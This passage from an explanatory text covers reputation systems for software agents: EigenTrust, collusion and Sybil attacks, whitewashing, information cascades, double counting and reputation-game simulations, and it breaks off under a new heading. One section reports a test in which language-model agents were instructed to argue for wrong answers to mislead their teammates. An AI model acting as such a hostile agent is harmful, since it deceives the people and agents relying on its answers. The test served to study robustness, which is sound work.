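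The exact thresholds depend on the setup. *Believing Others*, by Sen, Biswas and Debnath, describes an earlier version of the experiment in which they were about 35% for lone liars and 25% for colluding ones. Population size also matters. In a population of 500, selfish agents did better than cooperative ones even under the last rule, because each selfish agent could exploit many strangers once.

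The rule also faced an easy test, because Sen's selfish agents never helped anyone and so their lies never counted. The rule would count the opinions of a liar that did a few favors first. It treats good service as evidence of honest opinions, which is the inference from functional to referral trust that the purchasing agent should avoid. Sen acknowledges that a helpful agent may disparage a good partner to keep that partner free for itself, and suggests learning helpfulness and truthfulness separately.

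### Who keeps the scores

The simplest way to share opinions is to collect them in one central database, as eBay does with buyers' and sellers' ratings. Every agent then sees the same score, and a warning reaches everyone at once.

Klos and La Poutré (2004), in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*, give several reasons for not keeping reputations in a central store. A fault in the store affects the whole system, and every agent has to connect to it and use it. They also want separate communities to be able to form their own opinions of the same agent, which makes sense if the communities need different things from it.

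In this system, connected agents add each other's counts to their own, so the beta formula gives them the same estimate of a source. But warnings reach only connected agents, so a cheat expelled from one community may find customers in another. Agents that pass on totals can also count the same observation twice.

Klos and La Poutré designed this for agents that make mistakes but don't lie. In an open market, an agent could invent counts and pass them to its neighbors, with no central operator to check whether the dealings took place.

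### EigenTrust

In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina give every agent a single community-wide score without storing the scores centrally. They designed the method for file-sharing networks, in which users' computers, called peers, download files directly from one another. Some peers were answering requests with corrupted or fake files.

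The calculation has four steps:

1. Each agent subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with every other agent from its satisfactory ones, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their sum, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. This keeps a liar from awarding its friends a million points.
3. Each agent's new score is the sum of the ratings it has received, each multiplied by the rater's current score.
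4. The agents repeat step 3 until the scores stop changing.

The final scores are a *fixed point*, meaning that applying step 3 again does not change them. They form an eigenvector of the table of ratings, which explains the name. If an agent wanders through the community, moving from each agent to one which that agent rates, with probabilities equal to the ratings, then each agent's score is the share of time the wanderer spends there.

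#### Three honest agents and two colluders

Suppose A, B and C are honest firms, while X and Y collude. A has had eight more good dealings than bad with B and two more with C, so it rates B 0.8 and C 0.2. X has treated C well twice to win its trust. Y has cheated B three times, which counts as zero in B's ratings. X and Y each give the other their entire rating.

| Rater | A | B | C | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
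| A | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | – | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

All five start with a score of 0.20. After one round, B's score is 0.8 × 0.20 from A plus 0.4 × 0.20 from C, or 0.24. In every round, a fifth of C's score passes to X, and none of it comes back because X and Y rate only each other. The wanderer eventually steps from C to X and from then on moves only between X and Y. The colluders hold two thirds of all the trust after ten rounds and eventually hold all of it.

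EigenTrust prevents this by reserving a share *a* of the trust for a few *pre-trusted* agents, such as those run by the network's founders:

new score = (1 − *a*) × (score from step 3) + *a* × (agent's part of the pre-trusted share).

The wanderer now returns to a pre-trusted agent with probability *a* at every step. The last row below uses a share of 20%, all of it given to A:

| | A | B | C | X | Y |
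|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-trusted agent, after 1 round | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| No pre-trusted agent, after 10 rounds | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| A pre-trusted, fixed point | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The colluders' total falls from 100% to 14%. Y still has a score of 0.06, although it cheated the only honest agent that dealt with it. A larger pre-trusted share would reduce the colluders' total further, but it would also give A's opinions more weight and the rest of the community's less. If A joined the colluders, the pre-trusted share would help them, so Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few pre-trusted agents.

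Normalizing the ratings also discards information. A firm that has had good dealings with only one partner gives that partner its whole rating, whether they had one good dealing or a thousand. The scores are relative, so they don't show whether a community's best agent is excellent or just the least bad. Negative results become zero, so a known cheat gets the same rating as a stranger.

#### Keeping agents from computing their own scores

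An agent that calculated its own score could announce a high one. EigenTrust instead has several other peers calculate it, and chooses them with a mathematical function that makes the assignment hard to predict or control. If their answers differ, EigenTrust uses the majority answer. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a colluding group of more than 40% of the peers could influence these votes. Their experiments with larger groups assume that the peers calculate the scores correctly, so those results apply to a safer system than the one they describe.

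#### The original experiment

The simulated network had 63 good peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. The malicious peers were well connected and answered many requests. Good peers supplied a bad file by mistake 5% of the time.

When 40% of the peers were malicious and praised one another, about 87% of downloads were bad if peers chose their sources at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were bad, and half of those would have occurred without any malicious peers. EigenTrust was compared only with having no reputation system, so the results don't show how much better it is than a simpler one.

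Malicious peers did more damage when they supplied some good files. In a network of 53 good peers and 20 malicious ones, they did the most damage when half of their uploads were good, and 28% of all downloads were then bad. This strategy took effort, since they had to store and send good files.

Malicious peers were more efficient when they divided the work. Some acted as spies that supplied only good files, earned high scores, and used their ratings to promote partners that supplied only bad files. For every 500 good files the group uploaded, other peers downloaded about 5,000 bad ones, roughly twice as many as when each malicious peer mixed good and bad files. EigenTrust cannot counter spies because it treats peers that supply good files as honest raters. Sen's rule has the same weakness.

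In *Accurate Colluding Agents Detection by Reputation Measures*, Marcianò objects that EigenTrust flattens the scores of honest agents along with those of malicious ones, and proposes identifying colluders first. Two agents are suspect if they give each other high and similar ratings while the other agents trust them little. The last condition is needed because honest partners may also rate each other highly. In an example with 12 agents, the method identifies two colluding pairs without flagging three honest agents that rate one another highly.

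This test would catch X and Y if C's small rating of X fell below the threshold. It would miss a ring of three or more in which each agent praises only the next, which is how the colluders in the EigenTrust experiment were organized. It would also miss a spy whose partners don't praise it in return.

### One party with many names

Y could also be a second account that X opened, rather than a separate firm. In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many agents to multiply its influence. It doesn't have to recruit partners, share profits with them, or risk being betrayed by them.

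In the five-agent example, if X had no second account and rated nobody, EigenTrust would assign X's rating to the pre-trusted agent, and X's score would be 0.03. Opening account Y raises X's score to 0.08 and gives X's owner a total of 0.14 across the two accounts. More accounts would divide that total further without increasing it, because all the trust still enters through C's rating of X, and the wanderer returns to A after five steps on average.

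Dividing the 20% equally among all accounts, instead of reserving it for A, would remove this limit. The community would no longer have to decide in advance whom to trust, but every new fake account would receive part of the 20%. If 95 of 100 accounts were fake, the attacker would get 95% of that share.

#### Copying the whole community

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, showed that no symmetric reputation function is proof against fake identities, except trivial ones that rank everyone equally. A reputation function is *symmetric* if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are, so swapping two agents' names would swap their scores.

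To see why, suppose a pump supplier ranks tenth in a community of 50. Its owner opens 50 new accounts, one for each existing agent, and has them rate one another exactly as the real agents do. The community now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function uses only the pattern of ratings, so it gives the copy of the top-ranked supplier the same score as the real one. The owner now controls an account that ties for first place.

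The copies don't need any ratings from real agents. A better formula can't solve the problem, because the argument doesn't depend on how the function works. The community needs some information that the attacker can't copy, such as which accounts belong to the founders. EigenTrust has this information when it uses pre-trusted agents. The wanderer starts from them and never reaches the copied half, so every copy scores zero. But X still raised its score with a fake account, so breaking the symmetry is necessary but not enough to prevent manipulation through fake accounts.

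#### Measuring reputation from one agent's point of view

Cheng and Friedman found that some asymmetric reputation functions are proof against fake identities. These functions calculate reputation from a particular starting point, using the paths of trust that lead from it.

Suppose the purchasing agent trusts B at 0.9, and B trusts X at 0.5. One such function multiplies the ratings along each path and keeps the best result, so X's reputation with the purchasing agent is 0.45. X can open a thousand fake accounts that give high ratings to X and one another. Every path to these accounts runs through X, and no rating exceeds 1, so none of them can score above 0.45. A path that goes from X to a fake and back can't raise X's score either. A fake could score higher only by earning a rating from a real agent other than X.

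A related approach treats ratings as the capacities of pipes and measures how much trust can flow from the purchasing agent to X. The fake identities can rate each other as highly as they like, but any trust that reaches them must first flow through ratings given by real agents.

This protection has drawbacks. Each agent gets its own answer, and an agent with no contacts gets none. The best-path function also ignores agreement, so ten independent recommendations count for no more than the strongest one. Limiting each fake's score also doesn't limit how many times the owner can cheat. X could fully endorse ten accounts, and each could take one deposit and disappear. The purchasing agent should therefore lower its trust in X's recommendations when an account that X endorsed cheats.

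The last problem is especially serious in systems where agents earn the right to receive work by doing work for others. Seuken and Parkes showed in 2011 that no such system with three properties can prevent the most profitable kind of Sybil attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result does not hold under stricter definitions of benefit to the attacker, and sets out minimal requirements for resisting such attacks.

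### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

An agent can also drop an identity with a bad reputation and return under a new one, which is called *whitewashing*. Under the beta formula, a supplier with one good delivery and nine bad ones has a score of 0.17, and it can raise that to 0.5 by opening a new account.

EigenTrust removes this reward by giving strangers a score of zero, the same as known cheats. But if peers always chose sources with high scores, they would never try honest newcomers, so Kamvar and colleagues direct 10% of downloads to peers with a score of zero. An attacker can exploit this by opening thousands of accounts and abandoning each one after it sends one bad file. If 995 of 1,000 unknown peers are fakes, the five honest newcomers together get about one download in 2,000, so they have almost no chance to show that they are honest.

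Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick explained why this dilemma is hard to avoid in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). They studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players meet at random and can change their names freely. Nobody can tell a cheat with a new name from an honest newcomer, so both get the same treatment. Players therefore benefit from cheating unless newcomers lose at least as much as a player can gain by cheating, and honest newcomers have to suffer that loss too.

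Suppose a supplier can gain $1,000 by keeping a deposit, and an established name earns $50 a month more than a new one. To make cheating unprofitable, the community must distrust every newcomer for at least 20 months. If 50 honest suppliers join each year, together they lose $50,000. Friedman and Resnick proved that when names are free, no stable arrangement does much better than penalizing newcomers in some such way.

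The alternative is to make names expensive or impossible to replace:

| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | A new name costs as much as cheating gains | Keeps out honest agents with little money |
| Refundable deposit | Only cheats lose the money | Ties up capital, and someone must judge disputes |
| Puzzle that only people can solve | Slows down automated registration | Keeps out honest software agents |
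| Test of computing power or network address | Limits how many identities one machine can run | Favors attackers with many machines |
| One permanent name per party | A bad record can't be dropped | Requires an authority that checks identities, and makes early mistakes permanent |

An entry fee of $1,000 costs each newcomer as much as the 20 months of distrust, but the community receives the money. Much of the loss from distrust comes from good deals that never happen.

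Kamvar and colleagues preferred to counter fake identities with puzzles, such as reading distorted text in an image. That suits a network of people sharing music. It doesn't work in a market of software agents, because a puzzle can't admit honest programs while stopping dishonest ones.

Resource tests check whether identities have less computing power, storage or bandwidth than separate machines would. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that John Douceur proved such tests ineffective as a complete defense, although researchers still suggest them as a minimal one. Requiring different network addresses doesn't stop an attacker who controls many hijacked computers. The tests may still be worthwhile if an attack needs thousands of identities, but not if a dozen would be enough.

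Permanent names work best if they belong to an agent's owner rather than to the program. Otherwise a company could discard a program with a bad record and start another copy. Friedman and Resnick proposed a version that protects privacy, in which an authority gives each party one name per community but can't connect the name to the party. The authority still has to be sure that nobody registers twice.

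### Open agent networks in 2026

ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain published in August 2025, gives agents from different companies a common place to record identities and ratings. A client can record a numerical rating of an agent, tags describing what the rating concerns, and a link to further details. The blockchain makes the ratings public and hard to alter, but it doesn't establish that the client was independent of the agent or that the work was good.

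The standard acknowledges that Sybil attacks can inflate an agent's reputation. It leaves the choice of scoring method to whoever reads the ratings, which is sensible given Cheng and Friedman's result. Fake clients could easily manipulate a simple average of all ratings. A purchasing agent could instead count only ratings from clients that it or its trusted contacts know, but a new firm with no contacts would learn very little.

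*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping separate records for each kind of work instead of a single score, with each entry including how thoroughly someone checked the result. In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, according to automated tests. Another has completed only 50, with 88% success, but has done 30 security audits with 85% success, according to expert reviewers.

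A single score would probably favor the first agent. Under the proposal, the client looks only at the audit records and chooses the second. An agent with weaker evidence might still get the job if it put up a larger deposit, which it would lose if it did poor work. Agents with better records would also get access to more data and tools.

Separate records help with the trust problem that Sen and EigenTrust leave open, since a community could keep one for an agent's work and another for its ratings of others. But they also turn experienced agents into newcomers when they change roles, so the agent with 500 debugging tasks has to start almost from nothing as an auditor. Chishti and colleagues suggest low-risk trial tasks, demonstrations or larger deposits for agents without a record, but don't settle how to balance them.

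The proposal also moves some of the trust from clients to the verifiers who check the work. An agent could pay a verifier to approve bad work, or run the verifier itself. Chishti and colleagues recommend assigning verifiers at random and having others repeat important checks. Random assignment helps only if most verifiers are honest and independent, so if an attacker can register enough fake verifiers, they will still be chosen often. Chishti and colleagues have not tested the framework in experiments. They also rank the types of check without saying how much more an expert review should count than an automated test, and calculating a score would require those weights.

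#### Limiting what witnesses can change

In a third approach, every agent keeps its own scores and treats other agents' opinions as weaker evidence. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) uses this approach in RAPS, a system for teams of language-model agents. Agents describe the messages they can handle, and RAPS passes each new message to suitable agents with good reputations.

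Each agent keeps three beta estimates for every other agent: how well that agent has behaved in first-hand dealings, how far to trust it as a witness, and its overall reputation. A language model checks each message the agent receives and supplies the first-hand evidence. The agent can also ask witnesses for their first-hand counts. It accepts these counts if it already trusts the witness or if they are reasonably close to its current estimate. It then multiplies them by a discount between 0 and 1 and adds them to the overall reputation.

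The formula discounts each witness's report but doesn't limit their sum, so indirect evidence can overwhelm direct experience, although Li and colleagues write that the discount prevents this. With a discount of 0.1, 20 witnesses that each claim 50 observations add the equivalent of 100 observations, which would outweigh an agent's own ten dealings ten to one. The formula also adds a witness's whole record each time the agent consults that witness, so the same observations can count repeatedly.

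Checking whether a report is close to the current estimate gives little protection to an agent with no experience. The check divides the difference between the two estimates by their combined uncertainty. The agent starts at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.289, so even the most extreme report is at most 0.5 / 0.289, or 1.73, standard deviations away. If the agent rejects only reports more than two standard deviations away, it will accept any report at first. A fixed limit on the witnesses' combined weight would be safer. For example, all witnesses together could count for no more than five direct observations until the agent has some experience of its own. However, the agent would then learn more slowly from honest witnesses.

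RAPS nevertheless performed very well in a test with hostile agents. Li and colleagues gave teams of five agents questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and instructed some of the agents to argue for wrong answers:

| Team | RAPS | RAPS without reputation | Best of the other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 truthful | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.3% |
| 3 truthful, 2 hostile | 84.3% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
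| 2 truthful, 3 hostile | 83.0% | 33.3% | 32.0% |

When most agents are hostile, any method that follows the majority should fail, as the other systems did. RAPS could succeed because each agent judged the messages for itself, so we learn little from the test about the value of shared opinions. Li and colleagues removed the message checks and the witness reports together, so the checks could account for the whole gain of almost 50 points. To measure what witnesses add, they would need to keep the checks, remove only the reports, and then let the hostile agents lie as witnesses too.

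## How shared reputation can spread false beliefs

A community of honest agents, each with a single identity, can still come to hold a false belief by exchanging reports. Each agent may weigh the reports it receives sensibly, and even skeptically, while the community loses track of how little anyone has observed.

### One rumor counted five times

Suppose the purchasing agent thinks a supplier is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. A source that is right 80% of the time says the supplier is insolvent. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so the odds of insolvency rise to 4 to 1.

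Now suppose the agent hears this from five firms, all repeating that one source. The correct odds are still 4 to 1, but if the agent treats the reports as independent, it multiplies its starting odds by 4 five times and gets 1,024 to 1, a probability of more than 99.9%.

Scoring each firm separately won't reveal the mistake. Each is right whenever the original source is right, so all five have the same respectable record. They are also wrong on the same occasions, but the agent can notice this only by comparing their records.

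An agent can mistake its own opinion for outside confirmation. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (Hamdi and Krishnamurthy, 2013) describes a customer who rates a restaurant poorly online. A second customer reads the rating and, partly because of it, also rates the restaurant poorly. The first customer then returns to the site, sees that someone else disliked the restaurant, and enters another poor rating. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy call this kind of double counting "data incest."

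#### Tracing reports to their origin

A receiver could avoid counting the same observation twice if each report included a record of the observations behind it. Truth maintenance systems keep such records within a single agent. But ratings usually arrive without them, as conclusions that combine what the rater observed with what it learned from other agents' reports.

Suppose Alder inspects a supplier's accounts and tells Birch and Cedar that they look bad. Birch and Cedar each inspect the accounts themselves, also find trouble, and combine their result with Alder's. If every inspection is right 80% of the time, Birch and Cedar each arrive at odds of 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, that the accounts are bad, and report those odds to the purchasing agent. If the agent multiplies the two reports, it gets 256 to 1, but three inspections justify only 64 to 1, because both reports include Alder's. The agent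 can correct this by dividing by 4 if it knows that both firms heard from Alder and what Alder told them.

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy have the rating site's administrator correct the shared estimate for everyone. They work out exactly which patterns of communication allow a complete correction, and show that some don't. The administrator also has to know who saw whose ratings and when, but a review site can log only the pages it shows a customer, not what the customer hears from a friend.

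Records of origin have other weaknesses. A liar can invent several origins for the same false claim. Two firms that investigate separately can make the same error, for instance by relying on the same false stock figures. A firm may refuse to name its sources because they are confidential or give it an advantage over competitors.

### When following others is rational

A community can stop learning even when every agent reasons correctly and avoids mistakes such as double counting. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of this in 1992, as did Abhijit Banerjee.

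In a simple version, buyers decide one after another whether to order from a new supplier, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each buyer privately inspects the supplier, and the inspection is right 80% of the time. The buyer also sees what earlier buyers decided, but not what their inspections found. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the buyer follows its own inspection.

The first buyer has only its own inspection to go on. The second buyer also ends up following its own, because a result that contradicts the first buyer's decision leaves the evidence balanced. Later buyers can therefore work out what both inspections found. The third buyer's odds that the supplier is good are:

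| First two buyers | Before inspecting | After a good inspection | After a bad inspection | Third buyer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordered | 16 | 64 | 4 | Orders either way |
| One ordered | 1 | 4 | 1/4 | Follows its inspection |
| Neither ordered | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 | Declines either way |

If the first two buyers both ordered, the third orders even when its own inspection finds a fault. The fourth buyer therefore learns nothing from the third's order and faces the same choice the third did, as does every later buyer. This is called an *information cascade*. The third buyer makes the best choice for itself, but no other buyer learns what its inspection found.

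If each inspection is right 80% of the time, the first two are both right 64% of the time, both wrong 4% of the time, and in conflict 32% of the time. After a conflict, the next two buyers start afresh, so the chance that the eventual cascade is wrong is 0.04 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 6%. If each inspection is right only 60% of the time, the chance is about 31%.

Adding more buyers doesn't reduce these figures. If 100 buyers published their inspection results instead, the majority would be wrong about 2% of the time if each inspection were 60% accurate, and less than one time in a billion if each were 80% accurate.

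A reputation system that counts 100 orders as 100 endorsements makes matters worse. If the cascade began with the first two buyers, all 100 orders together still provide only 16-to-1 evidence. Two colluding buyers could also start a cascade in favor of a bad supplier by ordering first, if the others took them for ordinary customers. But a cascade is easy to break. An inspection that is right 95% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 19, so a single bad result would outweigh all the orders.

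### Trust that follows agreement

Agents that trust only those whose beliefs resemble their own may still disagree even when every observation is published. A single receiver that judges sources this way can discredit honest ones. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) simulates a whole community of such agents.

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) points out that people who trust their own judgment can reasonably take someone's agreement with them as a sign that the other person has judged well.

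The simulated agents choose between two actions, A and B. They know that A succeeds half the time and that B is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is actually better. Each agent starts with a random credence, which is the probability it assigns to B being better. In each round, agents with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times and report the results truthfully to everyone. The others use A, which produces no new information.

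How far an agent trusts another's results depends on *d*, the difference between their credences. In one version,

probability that the results are real = 1 − min(1, *m* × *d*) × (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the probability the agent would have given to such results beforehand, and *m* sets how quickly trust falls. Two agents with the same credence trust each other completely. Once *m* × *d* reaches 1, the report has no effect. In between, the agent averages what it would believe if the results were real and what it would believe if they weren't, weighted by this probability.

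For example, suppose B succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and *m* is 2. An optimist has a credence of 0.6 that the rate is 60%, and a skeptic has a credence of 0.3. The optimist tries B ten times, succeeds seven times, and raises its credence to 0.88. The skeptic only partly believes these results, so its credence rises to 0.45. If it had fully believed them, it would have reached 0.68 and begun testing B itself. The gap between the two has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the skeptic will trust the optimist's next results even less. If the gap reaches 0.5, the skeptic will ignore them.

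O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents, with 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. When agents trusted everyone equally, every community reached a consensus, usually the right one. When agents' trust in each other depended on how much they agreed, 40% of runs across all settings ended with everyone believing the truth, 10% with everyone believing the falsehood, and 50% in lasting disagreement. A run counted as disagreement even if only one agent held out, and O'Connor and Weatherall warn that the percentages depend heavily on the settings. Greater distrust led to more false beliefs. When *m* was 1, agents never ignored one another completely and always reached a consensus, but they took two to three times as long.

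In another version, agents treated results from agents whose beliefs were very different from their own as evidence for the opposite conclusion. Lasting disagreement became slightly more common, and the skeptics became more than 99% sure of the false claim.

Nobody in these simulations lied, so distrust had little chance to help. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge this and cite a model by Holman and Bruner in which scientists did better when they could give less weight to a biased colleague. They suggest distrusting sources whose evidence persistently differs from most others'. This test resembles the majority filter for dishonest ratings, so it too would fail if most sources were dishonest or had copied the same error.

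### A reputation made of talk

In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), agents have little information except what others tell them. They talk in pairs, and only about how honest some agent is, either one of the two speakers or a third agent. Each agent wants others to consider it honest.

Each agent has a fixed honesty, which is the share of its statements that are honest. A statement consists of two numbers, roughly how many times the speaker thinks an agent has told the truth and how many times it has lied. These define a beta distribution, as in the beta reputation system. An honest speaker gives its real opinion, while a lying speaker starts from what it thinks the listener believes and shifts this upward for itself and its friends, or downward for its enemies. A speaker's friends are the agents that have spoken of it more favorably than most.

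The listener uses the speaker's reputation, how surprising the statement is, and two telltale signs to estimate the probability that the statement was honest. A lying speaker "blushes" 10% of the time, which proves the lie. If a speaker rates itself lower than the listener did, the listener treats this as a confession and believes it. The listener then revises its opinion of both the speaker and the agent they discussed. It stores each opinion as two numbers, so it cannot store conclusions such as "either Birch or Cedar is lying".

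#### Which liars did best

In the main experiments, a mostly dishonest agent talked with two others, whose honesty was 97% and 80%. Enßlin and colleagues gave the dishonest agent various strategies and ran each one 100 times:

| Strategy of the least honest agent | Its reputation, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Lies often, but sometimes gives its real opinion | 0.2 on average |
| Lies every time | 0.4 on average |
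| Lies every time, seeks out dishonest agents and flatters them | Highest average |
| Lies every time and praises itself to the agents with the best reputations | 0.4 on average, but most likely to exceed 0.95 |
| Lies every time, disparages its enemies and never blushes | 0.45 on average |

Lying every time worked better than lying often because the agent never confessed. The last strategy also badly damaged the other agents' reputations. In groups of five, the special strategies helped the liar less, and disparaging enemies gave the highest average.

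The agent that was honest 97% of the time had an average reputation of only about 0.65, even against the ordinary liar. Liars adapt their statements to what the listener already believes, while an honest agent says what it thinks, which can surprise the listener. In some runs, the other agents took the most honest agent for a liar, which Enßlin and colleagues call the Cassandra syndrome.

#### How liars came to believe in their own honesty

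Each agent also rates its own honesty, based on the lies it tells and on what others say about it. When others believed a liar's self-praise and repeated it, the liar took their statements as new evidence of its honesty. The agent that lied every time rated its own honesty at 0.26 on average, although the correct figure was 0. Some of the liars that praised themselves to reputable agents came to rate themselves almost as highly as others rated them.

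The agents make the same mistake as the restaurant customer. They compare each statement with what the same speaker told them last time and count only what is new, but they can't recognize their own claim when it comes back from someone else.

#### Wearing down a skeptic

In another test, one agent repeatedly told three listeners that it was almost perfectly honest. Listeners that took no account of surprise soon believed it. More skeptical listeners that began with a low or neutral opinion of the speaker trusted it even less at first. But they judged what was surprising by the median of their last ten surprises, so after five rounds of propaganda, extreme claims had become normal and the speaker's reputation began to rise. The listener that had been most skeptical changed its opinion the most. The effect wore off once the message was no longer new, but an attacker might need only one transaction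 before then. Designers can avoid this weakness by basing the threshold for surprise on reports the agent has checked, which an attacker can't influence just by talking more.

#### Fifty agents

*Information and Agreement in the Reputation Game Simulation* (Kainz, Bœhm and colleagues, 2022) reports a run of the game with 50 agents whose honesty ranged evenly from 0 to 100%. In most cases, an agent's contacts estimated its honesty to within 10 percentage points, so they learned a good deal from conversation alone. The worst errors were about the most and least honest agents. Some very honest agents got a reputation as habitual liars, and agents that never told the truth had better reputations than those that told it 8% of the time.

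Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. The agents that agreed most with others were very honest and had honest contacts, but having honest contacts didn't make agents noticeably better informed.

### When everyone talks about the same agent

In *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks*, Kainz, Sulik and colleagues (2026) replaced the least honest of the 50 agents with an influencer that also never told the truth but tried to raise its own reputation. In private, it flattered dishonest agents, which tended to praise it in return. In public, it praised itself to agents with good reputations, addressing five or six at a time on average, compared with about three for ordinary agents.

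Ordinary agents had limited attention and preferred to discuss agents they had already heard a lot about. The more the influencer talked about itself, the more everyone else talked about it too. For comparison, the researchers had ordinary agents choose whom to discuss at random. They ran each setup 100 times, for 300 rounds, in three types of network:

| Network | Influencer's reputation when agents discuss familiar agents | When they choose at random |
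|---|---|---|
| Small-world (close groups with links between them) | Often above 0.95 | About 0.1 |
| Ring (agents talk mostly to two neighbors) | Sometimes near 1, sometimes below 0.2 | Around 0.2 |
| Dense (anyone may talk to anyone) | Usually 0.5 to 0.95 | About 0.1 |

Without the campaign, an agent that always lied typically had a reputation of about 0.4 when agents discussed familiar topics. When topics were random, the influencer stayed in the conversation and at the center of small-world networks. But agents spent more time learning about one another, so they could better judge whose opinion of the influencer to trust.

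The change helped even when only a quarter of ordinary agents adopted it. In small-world networks, those agents formed the most accurate opinions of the influencer, and the other agents' opinions also improved. In ring networks, the change made little difference to the average.

Kainz and colleagues calculate reputation scores by adding up all the agents' counts as if their opinions were independent. An agent that has become very confident by hearing the same praise from several others therefore has a large effect on the score, so a reputation above 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that the typical agent was that impressed.

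### From simulated to deployed agents

*Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) finds that a wish to conform can also preserve false beliefs. It describes this kind of finding as a "how-possibly" result, which shows that a mechanism can produce an outcome but not how often it does so in practice. Enßlin and colleagues likewise call their numerical results possible scenarios and their agents' strategies ad hoc choices.

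These percentages therefore don't predict how often a market of software agents will go wrong. Deployed agents have some advantages over the simulated ones. The purchasing agent can count the pumps that arrive and record where it heard something. Deployed agents also have disadvantages, because software shows no embarrassment, an attacker may run several influencers at once, and agents built on the same language model may share the same mistakes. Experiments are needed to find out how readily such agents pass on falsehoods.

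*Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* calibrates its simulation against experiments in which people played a prisoner's dilemma and could fake their reputations. Cooperation survived, but honest players did worse because dishonest ones deceived them. The same pattern appeared in larger simulated groups and over longer periods. A marketplace operator that checks only whether trade continues could easily miss this harm. The researchers caution, however, that their model closely follows one experiment.

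### When pooling helps

Pooling works best when agents observe for themselves before they learn what others think. A marketplace could ask each buyer to record its inspection result before showing it the supplier's score. In the cascade model, this would give later buyers 100 inspections to learn from instead of two.

Receivers also need to know where reports come from. If the purchasing agent hears the same claim from five firms and can't tell where they got it, the cautious choice is to count the five reports as one. This wastes evidence if the firms investigated separately, so honest firms have a reason to reveal their sources.

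It also helps if agents use different skepticism strategies. Suppose one buyer in ten ignores everyone else and follows its own inspection, and the others know which buyers do this. After 100 buyers, the next one can use 11 independent inspections, including its own. If each is right 80% of the time, their majority is wrong about 1% of the time, compared with 6% for an ordinary cascade. However, the independent buyers are each wrong 20% of the time, and the information they provide mostly benefits others, so few agents will volunteer for that role unless someone pays them.

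## Paying and penalizing agents so that they report truthfully

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser point out in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004) that when ratings mostly benefit others, raters may stay silent or rate things they haven't examined. Staff at the discussion site Slashdot noticed moderators entering ratings faster than anyone could have read the comments.

Even raters who check what they are rating may have reasons to lie. They may want to be nice, or fear that the firm they criticize will retaliate. A buyer that has found a good source of scarce pumps may also want to keep it secret from its rivals.

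### Retaliation on eBay

The online marketplace eBay long let buyers and sellers rate each other as positive, neutral or negative, and posted each rating immediately. Buyers needed honest ratings more than sellers did, because they paid before the seller shipped. But a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and then give the buyer a matching one. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan (2018), in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that sellers of electronics responded with a negative or neutral rating to 37% of the negative or neutral ratings they received, and to 0.04% of the positive ones.

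A deal that goes wrong can annoy both sides, so matching complaints don't prove retaliation. The order of the ratings is better evidence. *Engineering Trust* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2012) examined about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. The correlation between the two ratings (where 1 means perfect agreement) was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so within a day of receiving one, but took about three days if the buyer's rating was positive.

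Many unhappy buyers seem to have left no rating. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Charles Wood estimated that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in 21% of transactions, yet 67% of the rated users in Bolton and colleagues' data had perfect records. The estimate depends on assumptions about why people don't leave ratings.

A seller's praise also prompted satisfied buyers to leave ratings of their own, so removing reciprocity could reduce the number of ratings. In 2005 the freelance site RentACoder switched to a *double-blind* system, which hides both ratings until both sides have rated or the deadline has passed. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, but programmers received fewer ratings. Buyers rated about 40% of transactions on Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers left ratings, compared with about 70% on eBay.

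#### What the reform changed

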